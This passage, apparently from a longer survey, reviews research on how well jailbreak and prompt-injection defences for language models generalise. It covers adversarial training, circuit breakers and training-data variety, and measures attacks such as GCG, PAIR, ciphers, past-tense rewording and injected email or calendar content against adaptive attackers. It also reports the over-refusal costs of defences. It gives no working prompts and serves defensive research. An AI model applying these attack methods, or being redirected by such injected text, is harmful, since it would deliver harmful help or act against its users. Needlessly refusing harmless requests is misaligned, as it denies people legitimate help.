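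AutoDAN's success rate depended heavily on the base model. ReFAT cut it from 77.4% to 28.5% on Mistral, from 13.0% to 6.5% on Gemma, and from 2.1% to 0.9% on Llama-3, which already resisted the attack before training. The human templates succeeded 5.5%, 6.5% and 9.9% of the time against the three ReFAT models, but on Llama-3 the judges had flagged 7.6% of answers even without an attack.

Yu and colleagues also attacked the models by removing the refusal direction directly. This succeeded 10.4% of the time against the ReFAT version of Llama-3, compared with 36.5% for CAT and 45.0% for LAT. But the ReFAT model had been trained on almost exactly this attack, which was new to the other two, so the comparison favours ReFAT.

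Some GCG prompts still jailbroke the ReFAT model by getting it to answer in Italian or very casual English. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from fairly plain English requests, so using a more varied set might help.

### No clean comparison of model sizes

None of these experiments trains two sizes of one model family with the same settings. Xhonneux and colleagues applied the same basic CAT recipe to models with 2, 3.8 and 7 billion parameters, but the models came from different families, and CAT's perturbation limits were much larger for the two smaller ones. The researchers didn't have the compute to try models with 70 billion parameters.

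The closest comparison of model sizes within one family combines results from two sources. CAT removed 93% of GCG's successes on Xhonneux and colleagues' Gemma 2B and 76% on Yu and colleagues' Gemma 7B. For PAIR, the figures are 45% and 61%. The larger model did worse against GCG but better against PAIR, and the requests, judges and training data all differed, so these results give no evidence of a size effect in either direction.

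Mazeika and colleagues found that size also made little difference in models without adversarial training. GCG succeeded 32.5%, 30.0% and 37.5% of the time against the 7, 13 and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, respectively, and there was no link between size and robustness within any of six model families. Ehghaghi and colleagues, however, found that GCG became less effective as Qwen2.5 grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so size may matter more among small models.

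### Circuit breakers

A related method changes the model's internal activations without training an attacker. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains the model so that its activations during a harmful answer move away from the original model's, while those on harmless text stay about the same. The harmful answer then breaks down partway, whatever prompt led to it. Because the training targets harmful content rather than particular attacks, one might expect it to work against any style of jailbreak.

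Robustness still depends on the new attack producing activations that the model was trained to treat as harmful. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke circuit-breaker models every time with improved attacks that could change the embeddings without limit. This doesn't show that text attacks would do as well. Xhonneux and colleagues' adversarially trained models also failed against unlimited embedding attacks, so the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers.

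### Whether jailbreaks share a mechanism

Training on one kind of internal change can protect against many jailbreaks only if those jailbreaks affect the model in similar ways. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found strong signs that they do. For each type of jailbreak, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between a model's activations with and without the jailbreak. In four chat models that were easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different types pointed in similar directions, with average cosines between 0.49 and 0.66. The vectors were most similar in the two largest models, which have 13 and 14 billion parameters.

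They then took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted a vector from the model's activations as it answered. A vector from one type of jailbreak usually stopped the other types too. Even a vector from GCG's gibberish suffixes stopped role-plays and other readable jailbreaks. On average, at most 4.5% of the jailbreaks still worked in these four models. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working, so noise alone can't explain the result.

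Part of what the vectors share is a weaker internal signal that the request is harmful. When Ball and colleagues removed this part from the vectors before subtracting them, 30% to 48% of jailbreaks still worked in three of the models, but only 6.6% did in the fourth, MPT 7B. The harmfulness signal is therefore important, but the jailbreaks have other things in common too. The jailbreaks that weakened the signal most also did not have the highest success rates.

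Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which attempts would succeed. On attack methods included in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time. They then left one method at a time out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes' mean accuracy was between 41% and 64% for four of the five models, and 74% to 79% for the fifth, Ministral 8B, which had no safety training.

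The low accuracies may exaggerate how different the attacks are. If a new attack shifts all its prompts in the same direction, a probe may classify nearly all of them as successful or nearly all as unsuccessful, even if it still ranks them correctly. The accuracy below 50% in two of the models would be consistent with such a shift. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that shared features could exist in a form their probes don't detect.

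The two results can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared the same request with and without a jailbreak, and found that successful jailbreaks push the model in a common direction. Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, and found that the features that predict success depend on the method. Different attacks could weaken the same refusal signal in different ways. It is also possible that subtracting a jailbreak vector simply pushes the model towards refusal, which would stop a jailbreak however it worked.

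The training results fit this partial overlap. If jailbreaks only removed one refusal direction, ReFAT should have stopped almost all of them, but PAIR still succeeded 21.8% of the time on Mistral. Kirch and colleagues found similar evidence when they tried to control models by adjusting their activations. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with 21.0% of harmful requests. Adjustments using a linear probe, which uses a single direction, reduced this to 15.2%, while those using a nonlinear probe reduced it to 4.8%. A defence that considers only one direction therefore probably misses part of what determines whether a model complies.

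### Simulating jailbroken activations

*Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tries to cover more of these internal changes without using any known jailbreaks. It starts from the activations of harmful requests that a model refuses and searches for directions that would move them into a jailbroken state. It then trains a separate steering mechanism to push these simulated states back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. The search and the steering mechanism are trained against each other, as in ordinary adversarial training, but the finished defence adjusts activations while the model runs.

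Across three language models and six families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. During training, the simulated states also came to cover more of the directions in which real jailbreaks move the activations. This is more direct evidence for the approach than success rates alone, because it measures whether the training perturbations resemble the unseen attacks. But all six families are well known, and a new style of jailbreak could move the activations in a direction the simulation doesn't cover.

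## Variety of jailbreaks in the training data

Developers can train a chat model on many kinds of written jailbreak, rather than perturbing its activations, in the hope that it learns to refuse harmful requests however they are worded. Joint training of image models on perturbations measured by several norms is based on a similar hope.

A more varied training set tends to have more examples, cover more families of attack, and include something that resembles the attack used in the test. To isolate the benefit of variety, an experiment would have to add families while keeping the number of examples fixed, then test on a family unlike any in the training set, and few experiments come close to this.

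### Why safety training leaves gaps

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. One, which they call competing objectives, arises because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the other aims. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of 32 test requests when they added rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and to none when they reversed those rules.

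The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, which arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may have learned to follow instructions in some encoding without having learned to refuse harmful ones in it. Encoding the requests raised the share of harmful answers from 3% to 34% on GPT-4, and from 0% to 38% on Claude v1.3.

Training on a wider variety of jailbreaks directly addresses mismatched generalisation by extending safety training to more kinds of text. It helps less with competing objectives, because examples can teach a model to prioritise refusal in the conflicts they cover but don't remove the conflict between the objectives.

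Training a model against one family of jailbreaks may do little to protect it from others, as Claude v1.3 shows. Wei and colleagues found signs that its developer had trained it against harmful role-play. The role-play prompt that worked best on GPT-4, with a success rate of 75%, never worked on Claude. Claude even refused a harmless question asked in the same way. Yet for each of the 32 requests tested, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded on Claude.

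In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied the same weaknesses in a small model trained on an artificial language. They gave two symbols the same meaning and left one of them out of safety training. Safety training separated the model's activations for safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters. Unsafe inputs that used the omitted symbol produced activations closer to the safe cluster, and the model processed these inputs as safe. The same two clusters appeared in Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

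### Larger models can read more kinds of attack

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve either problem and may worsen mismatched generalisation. When they gave encoded requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller of the two OpenAI models they tested, 91% of the answers were unclear, mostly because the model couldn't understand the request, and only 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could read the encoding, so the attack worked on it. As models learn to read more formats and combinations of formats, safety training has to cover more of them.

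The argument depends on safety training generalising less well than the model's other abilities as size increases. If larger models were also better at applying a refusal learned in one format to another, the gap between the two could shrink. Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 can't settle this, because their safety training also differed. An old weakness also shrank between the two models, with the role-play prompt succeeding 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4.

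Encodings seem to have remained useful to attackers. Of the 28 jailbreaks collected for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), 19 rely on ciphers. Most of the 28 come from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The collection isn't a random sample of attacks, but it fits what Wei and colleagues predicted.

### Thousands of tactics from real conversations

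For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and three universities looked for jailbreak tactics in logs of real chatbot conversations. They described 35 tactics by hand, then had GPT-4 search about 17,000 prompts for these and new ones. After merging duplicates, they had about 5,700 tactics. Language models then combined two to seven tactics at a time to disguise harmful requests.

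The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples of four kinds: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless lookalikes of each. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples with refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The table's first three result columns give attack success rates (%), and the last gives the percentage of harmless jailbreak lookalikes the model refused.

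| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak attacks | Human-written templates | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

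Training on plain requests gave only about 20% as much protection against the WildJailbreak attacks as training on jailbreaks and their lookalikes did. Training on jailbreaks gave about 67% of the available protection against plain requests, so a developer can't assume that a model trained on difficult disguises will also refuse undisguised requests.

The WildJailbreak test prompts were new, but they used tactics from the same pool as the training prompts, so the 2.5% is a result of direct training. The human-written templates are a better test of carryover because they come from a separate collection, although similar prompts probably appear in the chat logs. Jailbreak data helped much more than plain data on these templates. But on another outside set of simple templates, the two kinds of data did about equally well, with refusal rates of 79.8% and 80.0%.

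Adding harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks to the training data improved carryover surprisingly much, cutting the success rate of the human-written templates from 44.3% to 16.0%. A model trained only on jailbreaks can learn to refuse anything that resembles them, which doesn't help against jailbreaks that look different. The harmless lookalikes may train it to respond to the request itself. This explanation is a guess, and adding the lookalikes also increased the total number of examples.

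The team also varied the amount of safety data. Adding 2,000 examples improved safety a lot, but the model needed up to 60,000 to score above 95% on a combined measure of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. All these mixes drew on the same pool of tactics, so comparing them doesn't show whether training on 5,000 tactics protects better than training on 50.

### One example and a thousand variants

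Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a defence can adapt after seeing a single example of a new attack. They used six families of attacks, including encodings, attacks spread over several turns, and prompts that another model keeps rewriting. For each family, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variants of the observed example, aimed at different harmful requests. The best defence used these variants to fine-tune Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter filter that checks prompts before the chat model answers.

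This reduced attack success by 99.6% for new prompts in the same six styles and by 93.6% for altered versions of those styles, such as a different encoding or a different story around the request. Peng and colleagues call the altered versions "out-of-distribution", but each was a variant of a style with an example in training. The results therefore show carryover to new variants of the trained styles but do not measure carryover to other styles.

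Within those limits, the experiment isolates variety better than most. When Peng and colleagues used fewer generated variants, they repeated examples to keep the dataset the same size. The average attack success rate across known and altered styles was about 12% with no generated variants and 1.3% with the maximum. Since the dataset size didn't change, the gain must come from the differences between the variants. The quality of the variants mattered less: replacing the weakest generating model with the strongest lowered the success rate by about 40%, and the rate didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger.

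Filters made of text-matching rules did very well on the original styles after one example, but their performance fell much more than the fine-tuned filter's when the style changed. This is expected because the rules match particular wording.

The fine-tuned filter partly addresses Wei and colleagues' warning that a weak filter can't catch requests it can't decode. A small filter may be able to recognise encoded text without decoding it. But it would probably also block harmless encoded messages, and a test on ordinary user requests might contain too few of those to reveal the problem.

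Peng and colleagues contrast rapid response with automated searches for new and diverse attacks, such as Rainbow Teaming (2024) by Samvelyan and colleagues. They suggest that combining the two could improve protection against altered styles. With rapid response alone, a new family of attacks will succeed until someone notices it, which is inadequate if a single harmful answer can do great damage.

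### Tests that leave out whole families

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a stricter split and trains its defence on five attacks that place a request inside a fixed template. The test adds a sixth template, chosen because its structure differs most from the others, and six attacks that rewrite the request itself. This separates moderately new attacks from very new ones. But the training set always has the same five attacks, so the experiment doesn't measure how much protection each additional family brings.

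Other tests use prompts from a different source than the training data but don't sort them by attack family. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains on role-play, added strings of text, and harmful requests hidden in long lists of harmless ones. The training set includes only the 830 to 1,330 cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. The test prompts include human-labelled jailbreak attempts from another collection, some of which may use the same tactics as the training prompts.

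An early version of *GuardNet* (2026), a small jailbreak detector, did well on data like its training set but had an F1 score of only 0.46 on an outside dataset. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Better regularisation with the same data raised F1 by about 0.05, while removing some of the data sources from a later version lowered it by about 0.16. This suggests that variety matters more than regularisation, but removing sources also left fewer training examples, which could explain some of the drop.

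### When plain requests seem to be enough

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from adding jailbreak families to the training data. Its defence leaves a chat model's weights unchanged and adjusts a fifth of its attention heads, which carry information between tokens. For each token in the prompt, it multiplies a selected head's output by a number between one fifth and five. It simultaneously learns which heads to adjust and by how much, from as few as 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts.

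Obidov and colleagues compared training on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG prompts and an equal mix of the three. The table gives the percentage of attacks refused, averaged over five chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests refused.

| Harmful training examples | All nine attack types | Human-written | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests refused |
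|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 57.2 | 69.5 | 48.9 | 8.6 |
| 15 plain | 96.4 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 93.8 | 10.3 |
| 15 human-written | 98.3 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 11.1 |
| 15 GCG | 97.2 | 93.7 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 11.4 |
| 5 of each | 96.6 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 92.3 | 10.1 |
| 20 of each | 99.1 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 13.0 |

When each training set had 15 harmful examples, training on a mix of three families worked no better overall than using plain requests alone, and worse than using human-written jailbreaks alone. The mix had the lowest score of the trained versions against human-written jailbreaks, although these made up a third of its harmful examples. Using four times as many examples from the same three families reduced the share of attacks that got through from 3.4% to about 1%. So the number of examples mattered more here than the number of families.

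Similarity between the training and test attacks also seems to have mattered. Training on human-written jailbreaks protected best against PAIR, which also produces readable prompts, while training on GCG's strings protected slightly less well than training on plain requests.

The test was probably too easy to show much benefit from variety. The undefended models already refused 71% of the attacks, and every trained version refused over 96%. The judge model disagreed with human raters on 2.8% of answers, far more than the 0.14-point difference between training on plain requests and training on the mix. Six of the nine attack types search for tokens in much the same way as GCG, and one is the plain request. None uses encodings or several turns, the styles that mismatched generalisation would make most dangerous.

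The standard test also presumably reused attack prompts written against the undefended models, rather than against the trained models being tested, because the undefended models have identical scores for GCG and PAIR in this test and in a separate adaptive test. When Obidov and colleagues optimised attacks against the version trained on plain requests, the refusal rate fell from 95.6% to 88.9% for GCG and from 93.8% to 81.5% for PAIR. They didn't repeat this with the version trained on three families, though doing so might have shown a difference.

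The choice of starting model helps to explain why training on plain requests achieved so much more here than in the WildJailbreak experiments. Obidov and colleagues started with finished chat models that already refused harmful requests, and trained them on similar refusals. The WildTeaming group fine-tuned a base model on data from which they had removed refusals. Training on plain requests may be enough to strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse, but not to teach a base model to recognise disguised requests.

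### Ordinary rewordings

A simple rewording can take a harmful request outside what safety training covers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried up to 20 versions of each request and counted a success if any version worked. The table gives success rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

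| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |

R2D2, the only model here adversarially trained against GCG, did worst. That training made token-search attacks almost useless against it but gave it little protection against a change of tense. GPT-4o had a similar gap. GCG strings made for another model succeeded only 1% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 47% on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4o was still vulnerable to the simple new attack of changing the tense.

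Repeated attempts explain part of these rates, but a single past-tense version worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. The rates also depend on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the past-tense rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2, so R2D2 would no longer have the highest rate.

OpenAI had trained the two o1 models, the newest in the test, to reason about its usage policies before answering. The attack still mostly worked on them, though many answers were less specific and less useful to an attacker. The filters in front of these models blocked 78% of direct requests and 27% of past-tense ones. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since had time to add past-tense examples, so these rates may not apply to current models.

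In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) generated about 1,000 natural questions related to each of 100 harmful requests, without asking for jailbreaks. For 89% of the requests, at least one question got a harmful answer from GPT-4o. Simple paraphrases succeeded for 67%. Repeating the original request 100 times succeeded for only 3%, so the new wording mattered, not just the number of attempts.

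These figures sound worse than the model's typical behaviour. On average, only 36 of the 1,000 related questions and 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases worked on GPT-4o, so refusal training had carried over to the great majority of rewordings. Someone who tries hundreds of versions will usually get through, even though a single attempt will usually be refused.

Defences that rely on jailbreaks looking odd don't close this gap. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a defence that randomly alters the prompt and compares the answers reduced GCG's success rate from 47% to zero, but reduced that of the related questions only from 95% to 82%.

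### The cost in wrongful refusals

Adding the missing kind of request to the training data protects a model against it, but can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They kept these training examples fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in. The table gives the results in per cent.

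| Refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

The model could evidently learn to refuse past-tense requests, so the original failure came from its training data rather than a lack of ability. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, it blocked most of the attacks with little over-refusal, but blocking all of them meant refusing about a fifth of the borderline requests. The experiment trained the model directly on past-tense requests and didn't test whether it would also refuse harmful requests put in the future tense or reworded in other ways.

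Harmless examples need variety as well. In the WildJailbreak experiments, the model trained only on jailbreaks refused 54.8% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Adding harmless prompts in that style to the training data reduced this to 2.8%. The two models refused similar shares of harmless requests in plain language (7.2% and 6.8%), so a developer who tested only those requests would have missed the problem.

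The extent of retraining also affects how well a model handles harmless requests. AttentionSwitch raised wrongful refusals of dangerous-sounding requests from 8.6% to between 10% and 13%. When Obidov and colleagues instead fine-tuned whole models on the same 30 examples from three families, the models refused 96% of attacks but gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary requests. A model can therefore refuse most unseen jailbreaks simply because it has stopped giving helpful answers to most requests.

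### Whether larger models gain more from variety

There is very little evidence on how the benefit of variety changes with model size. The cleanest comparison is in *WildTeaming at Scale*, which trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the same data. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time against the smaller model and 1.5% against the larger, while human-written templates succeeded 14.0% and 10.7% of the time. The larger model is slightly safer, but the team trained it only on the full mix, so it is unclear whether the jailbreaks helped it more than they helped the smaller one.

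AttentionSwitch gives weak evidence that larger models gain more. The table shows the percentage-point change in the overall refusal rate when training used a different set of 15 harmful examples instead of 15 plain requests.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Mix of three families | Human-written only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 7 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | −1.4 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
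| Vicuna | 13 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Gemma-3 | 27 | +1.8 | +1.9 |

The benefit of training on the mix rises with model size, but the benefit of training on human-written jailbreaks doesn't. The three larger models refused over 98% of attacks whatever the training data, and differences this small could easily come from something other than size, because the five models come from different families and had different safety training.

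The past-tense results show no consistent effect of size either. GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview slightly better than o1-mini. To test Wei and colleagues' argument properly, researchers would have to train several sizes of one model on the same number of jailbreaks from two, five or ten families, and then test them on an encoding that only the larger ones can read. They would also have to count failures to understand the encoding separately from refusals, or a small model would look safer just because it is less able.

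## Adversarially trained chat models against adaptive attackers

The models that Obidov and colleagues adversarially trained did worse against newly optimised jailbreaks than against old ones. The old jailbreaks were held-out attacks, which are absent from training but do not change in response to the model. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

A stored list of jailbreaks from another source can serve as a held-out attack, but it isn't adaptive. If an attacker takes a search method used in training and runs it again on the finished model, the attack is adaptive but not new in kind.

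### Averages and repeated attempts

Suppose a chat model refuses 990 of 1,000 stored jailbreaks, so the attack success rate is 1%. If every new attempt also has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This chance is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500.

A model that always complied with one request in a hundred and never with the others would have the same 1% average. Extra attempts wouldn't help the attacker in that case, but the average alone doesn't show which case applies.

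Real models seem to fall in between. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 under prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a webpage or an email. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised the rate to 78.6%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% within ten attempts, so some cases must have been much harder than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

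### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-evaluated twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They used automated searches that learned from the defended system's responses, and for many defences they also held a public contest. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand.

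Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Those that only changed the prompt failed at least 95% of the time. Another defence checks for injections by running the agent twice. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and at least 95% of the time when the attacker did. PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters, let 71% of attacks through.

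The three defences that relied on training did no better:

- Circuit Breakers failed on 100% of the HarmBench requests. Schwinn had already broken this defence by changing the embeddings directly, and these attacks did it with ordinary text.
- StruQ is meant to stop a model from following instructions hidden in its data. The attacker tried to make it print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task, and succeeded in every case tested.
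- Meta SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the stored attacks of AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents. Against an adaptive search, the rate was 96%.

Meta SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3 70B, so its results can be compared with the original model's. The table gives percentages from Nasr and colleagues, except in the last column, which gives the median number of queries before the search first succeeded. The median excludes scenarios in which the search did not succeed within 800 queries.

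| Model | Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | none | 57 | 35 | 100 | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | none | 73 | 5 | 96 | 37 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | PIGuard | 31 | 1 | 61 | 45 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | PIGuard | 38 | 0 | 64 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 72 | 0 | 75 | 58 |

The training reduced the fixed attack's successes by 86% and the adaptive search's by 4%, though the search needed more than twice as many queries. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the search did in three quarters of scenarios.

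These failures don't show that adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues define it would fail. Circuit Breakers trains without an attacker, and Meta SecAlign learned from fixed templates in a setting without tools, so the AgentDojo test changed the setting as well as the attack. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on fixed or weak attacks does not generalise. They add that meaningful robustness has come only from training that optimises the attack as the model learns, and only against the kinds of attack it optimises.

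Their experiments support the first claim well. The evidence for the second comes mainly from image classifiers, because the twelve defences include no chat model trained that way. The closest is Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a min-max objective, and the attacks got past it in every case.

### What people found in the contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, and together they beat all 40 challenges. Yet most individual submissions failed. The average success rate was 1.1% against GPT-5 with one of the defences and 0.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, low enough to make these systems look safe if it were the only measure.

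In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people because hundreds of them started separately, while the search started only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Automated attackers have since improved. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an attacker model of the same name succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the prompt-injection scenarios tested, compared with 13% for human testers. A test that uses only one kind of attacker can therefore miss many successful attacks, and which kind is stronger may change within a year.

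### Gemini and indirect prompt injection

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models on indirect prompt injections and then tested them. These attacks hide instructions in outside data that the model reads while working for a user. The same automated search algorithms produced the attacks for training and testing. Training included an email scenario but not a calendar scenario.

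After training, the success rate of old attacks replayed unchanged fell from 92% to 18%. But when TAP searched again against the trained model, it succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario.

Both scenarios used a familiar search algorithm, so most of the protection suggested by the replayed attacks disappeared without any new style of attack. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time after training, so training can have lowered its success rate by at most 5.4 points. The defense the model learned was evidently specific to the kind of task as well as to the attack.

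More capable Gemini models were not automatically safer. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that a model which can follow more kinds of instruction also gives attackers more ways to exploit it. The results for undefended models in the re-evaluation of twelve defences are also consistent with this. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, usually within a few queries, but failed against GPT-5 Mini, a cheaper model from another company, in a quarter of them.

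### Newer models and attackers left out of training

GPT-Red comes closer to true adversarial training than the three training defences above. OpenAI trained the attacker and a varied group of defender models against each other, then trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections from the finished attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading version, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which a user tries to override a developer's instructions. But GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks, so this result mostly measures the effect of training on the same attacker's injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

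OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives better evidence on new attackers. It tests models on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused without the public product's extra safeguards.

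| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 73.8 | 85.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 77.0 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 98.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 91.5 |

OpenAI does not report the two halves separately, but the totals let us calculate Astra's minimum refusal rate on the held-out attacker's prompts. In the high-risk biology category, Astra failed on 2.7% of all prompts. Even if every failure came from the held-out half, it refused 94.6% of that half. The same calculation gives a minimum of 83.0% for cyber and higher minimums for the other categories. Astra's robustness therefore carried over well to this attacker's stored prompts. The minimums for GPT-6 Luna are too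 low to show whether its robustness carried over, at 46.0% for severe biology.

The gap between generations is probably exaggerated, because the attackers chose these prompts to defeat the older models. Astra would also do badly on prompts written to defeat it.

Comparing the three GPT-6 models avoids most of this problem, because OpenAI says they had the same types of data and training. Astra, the most capable, did best in all five categories, and Sol, a cheaper model, beat Luna, the cheapest, in four. If price roughly tracks size, this suggests that larger models resist held-out jailbreaks better. But OpenAI doesn't give sizes or say whether the three had equal amounts of robustness training, and it warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much. The table also doesn't include versions of the models without robustness training, so it can't show whether more of the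 robustness gained in training carries over to held-out jailbreaks, as a share, in the larger models.

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. It held these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the training attackers. A model passed only if it avoided unsafe help in all n attempts, so a good average could not hide occasional failures. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, and this result is the most direct evidence that robustness carries over to adaptive attackers in a production model.

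Known jailbreaks made no progress against Astra with its safeguards on. New automated searches found more jailbreaks that worked, and OpenAI then added protections against them. One measured part of the search took about 200,000 GPU-hours, or a thousand GPUs running for just over eight days. Four outside organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

Outside tests of Anthropic's models also found them more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than to fixed ones. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive search succeeded on 11.5% of requests with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 was more resistant. An expanded version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*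 (2026), added Fable 5.1 and stricter judging, and again found that adaptive attacks caused most of the remaining failures. These studies compare finished products, so they can't show how much of the resistance comes from adversarial training.

According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injection in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. That result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2% even if the scenarios were a random sample, and attackers don't choose at random. On a separate benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

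### Gains from filters and added instructions

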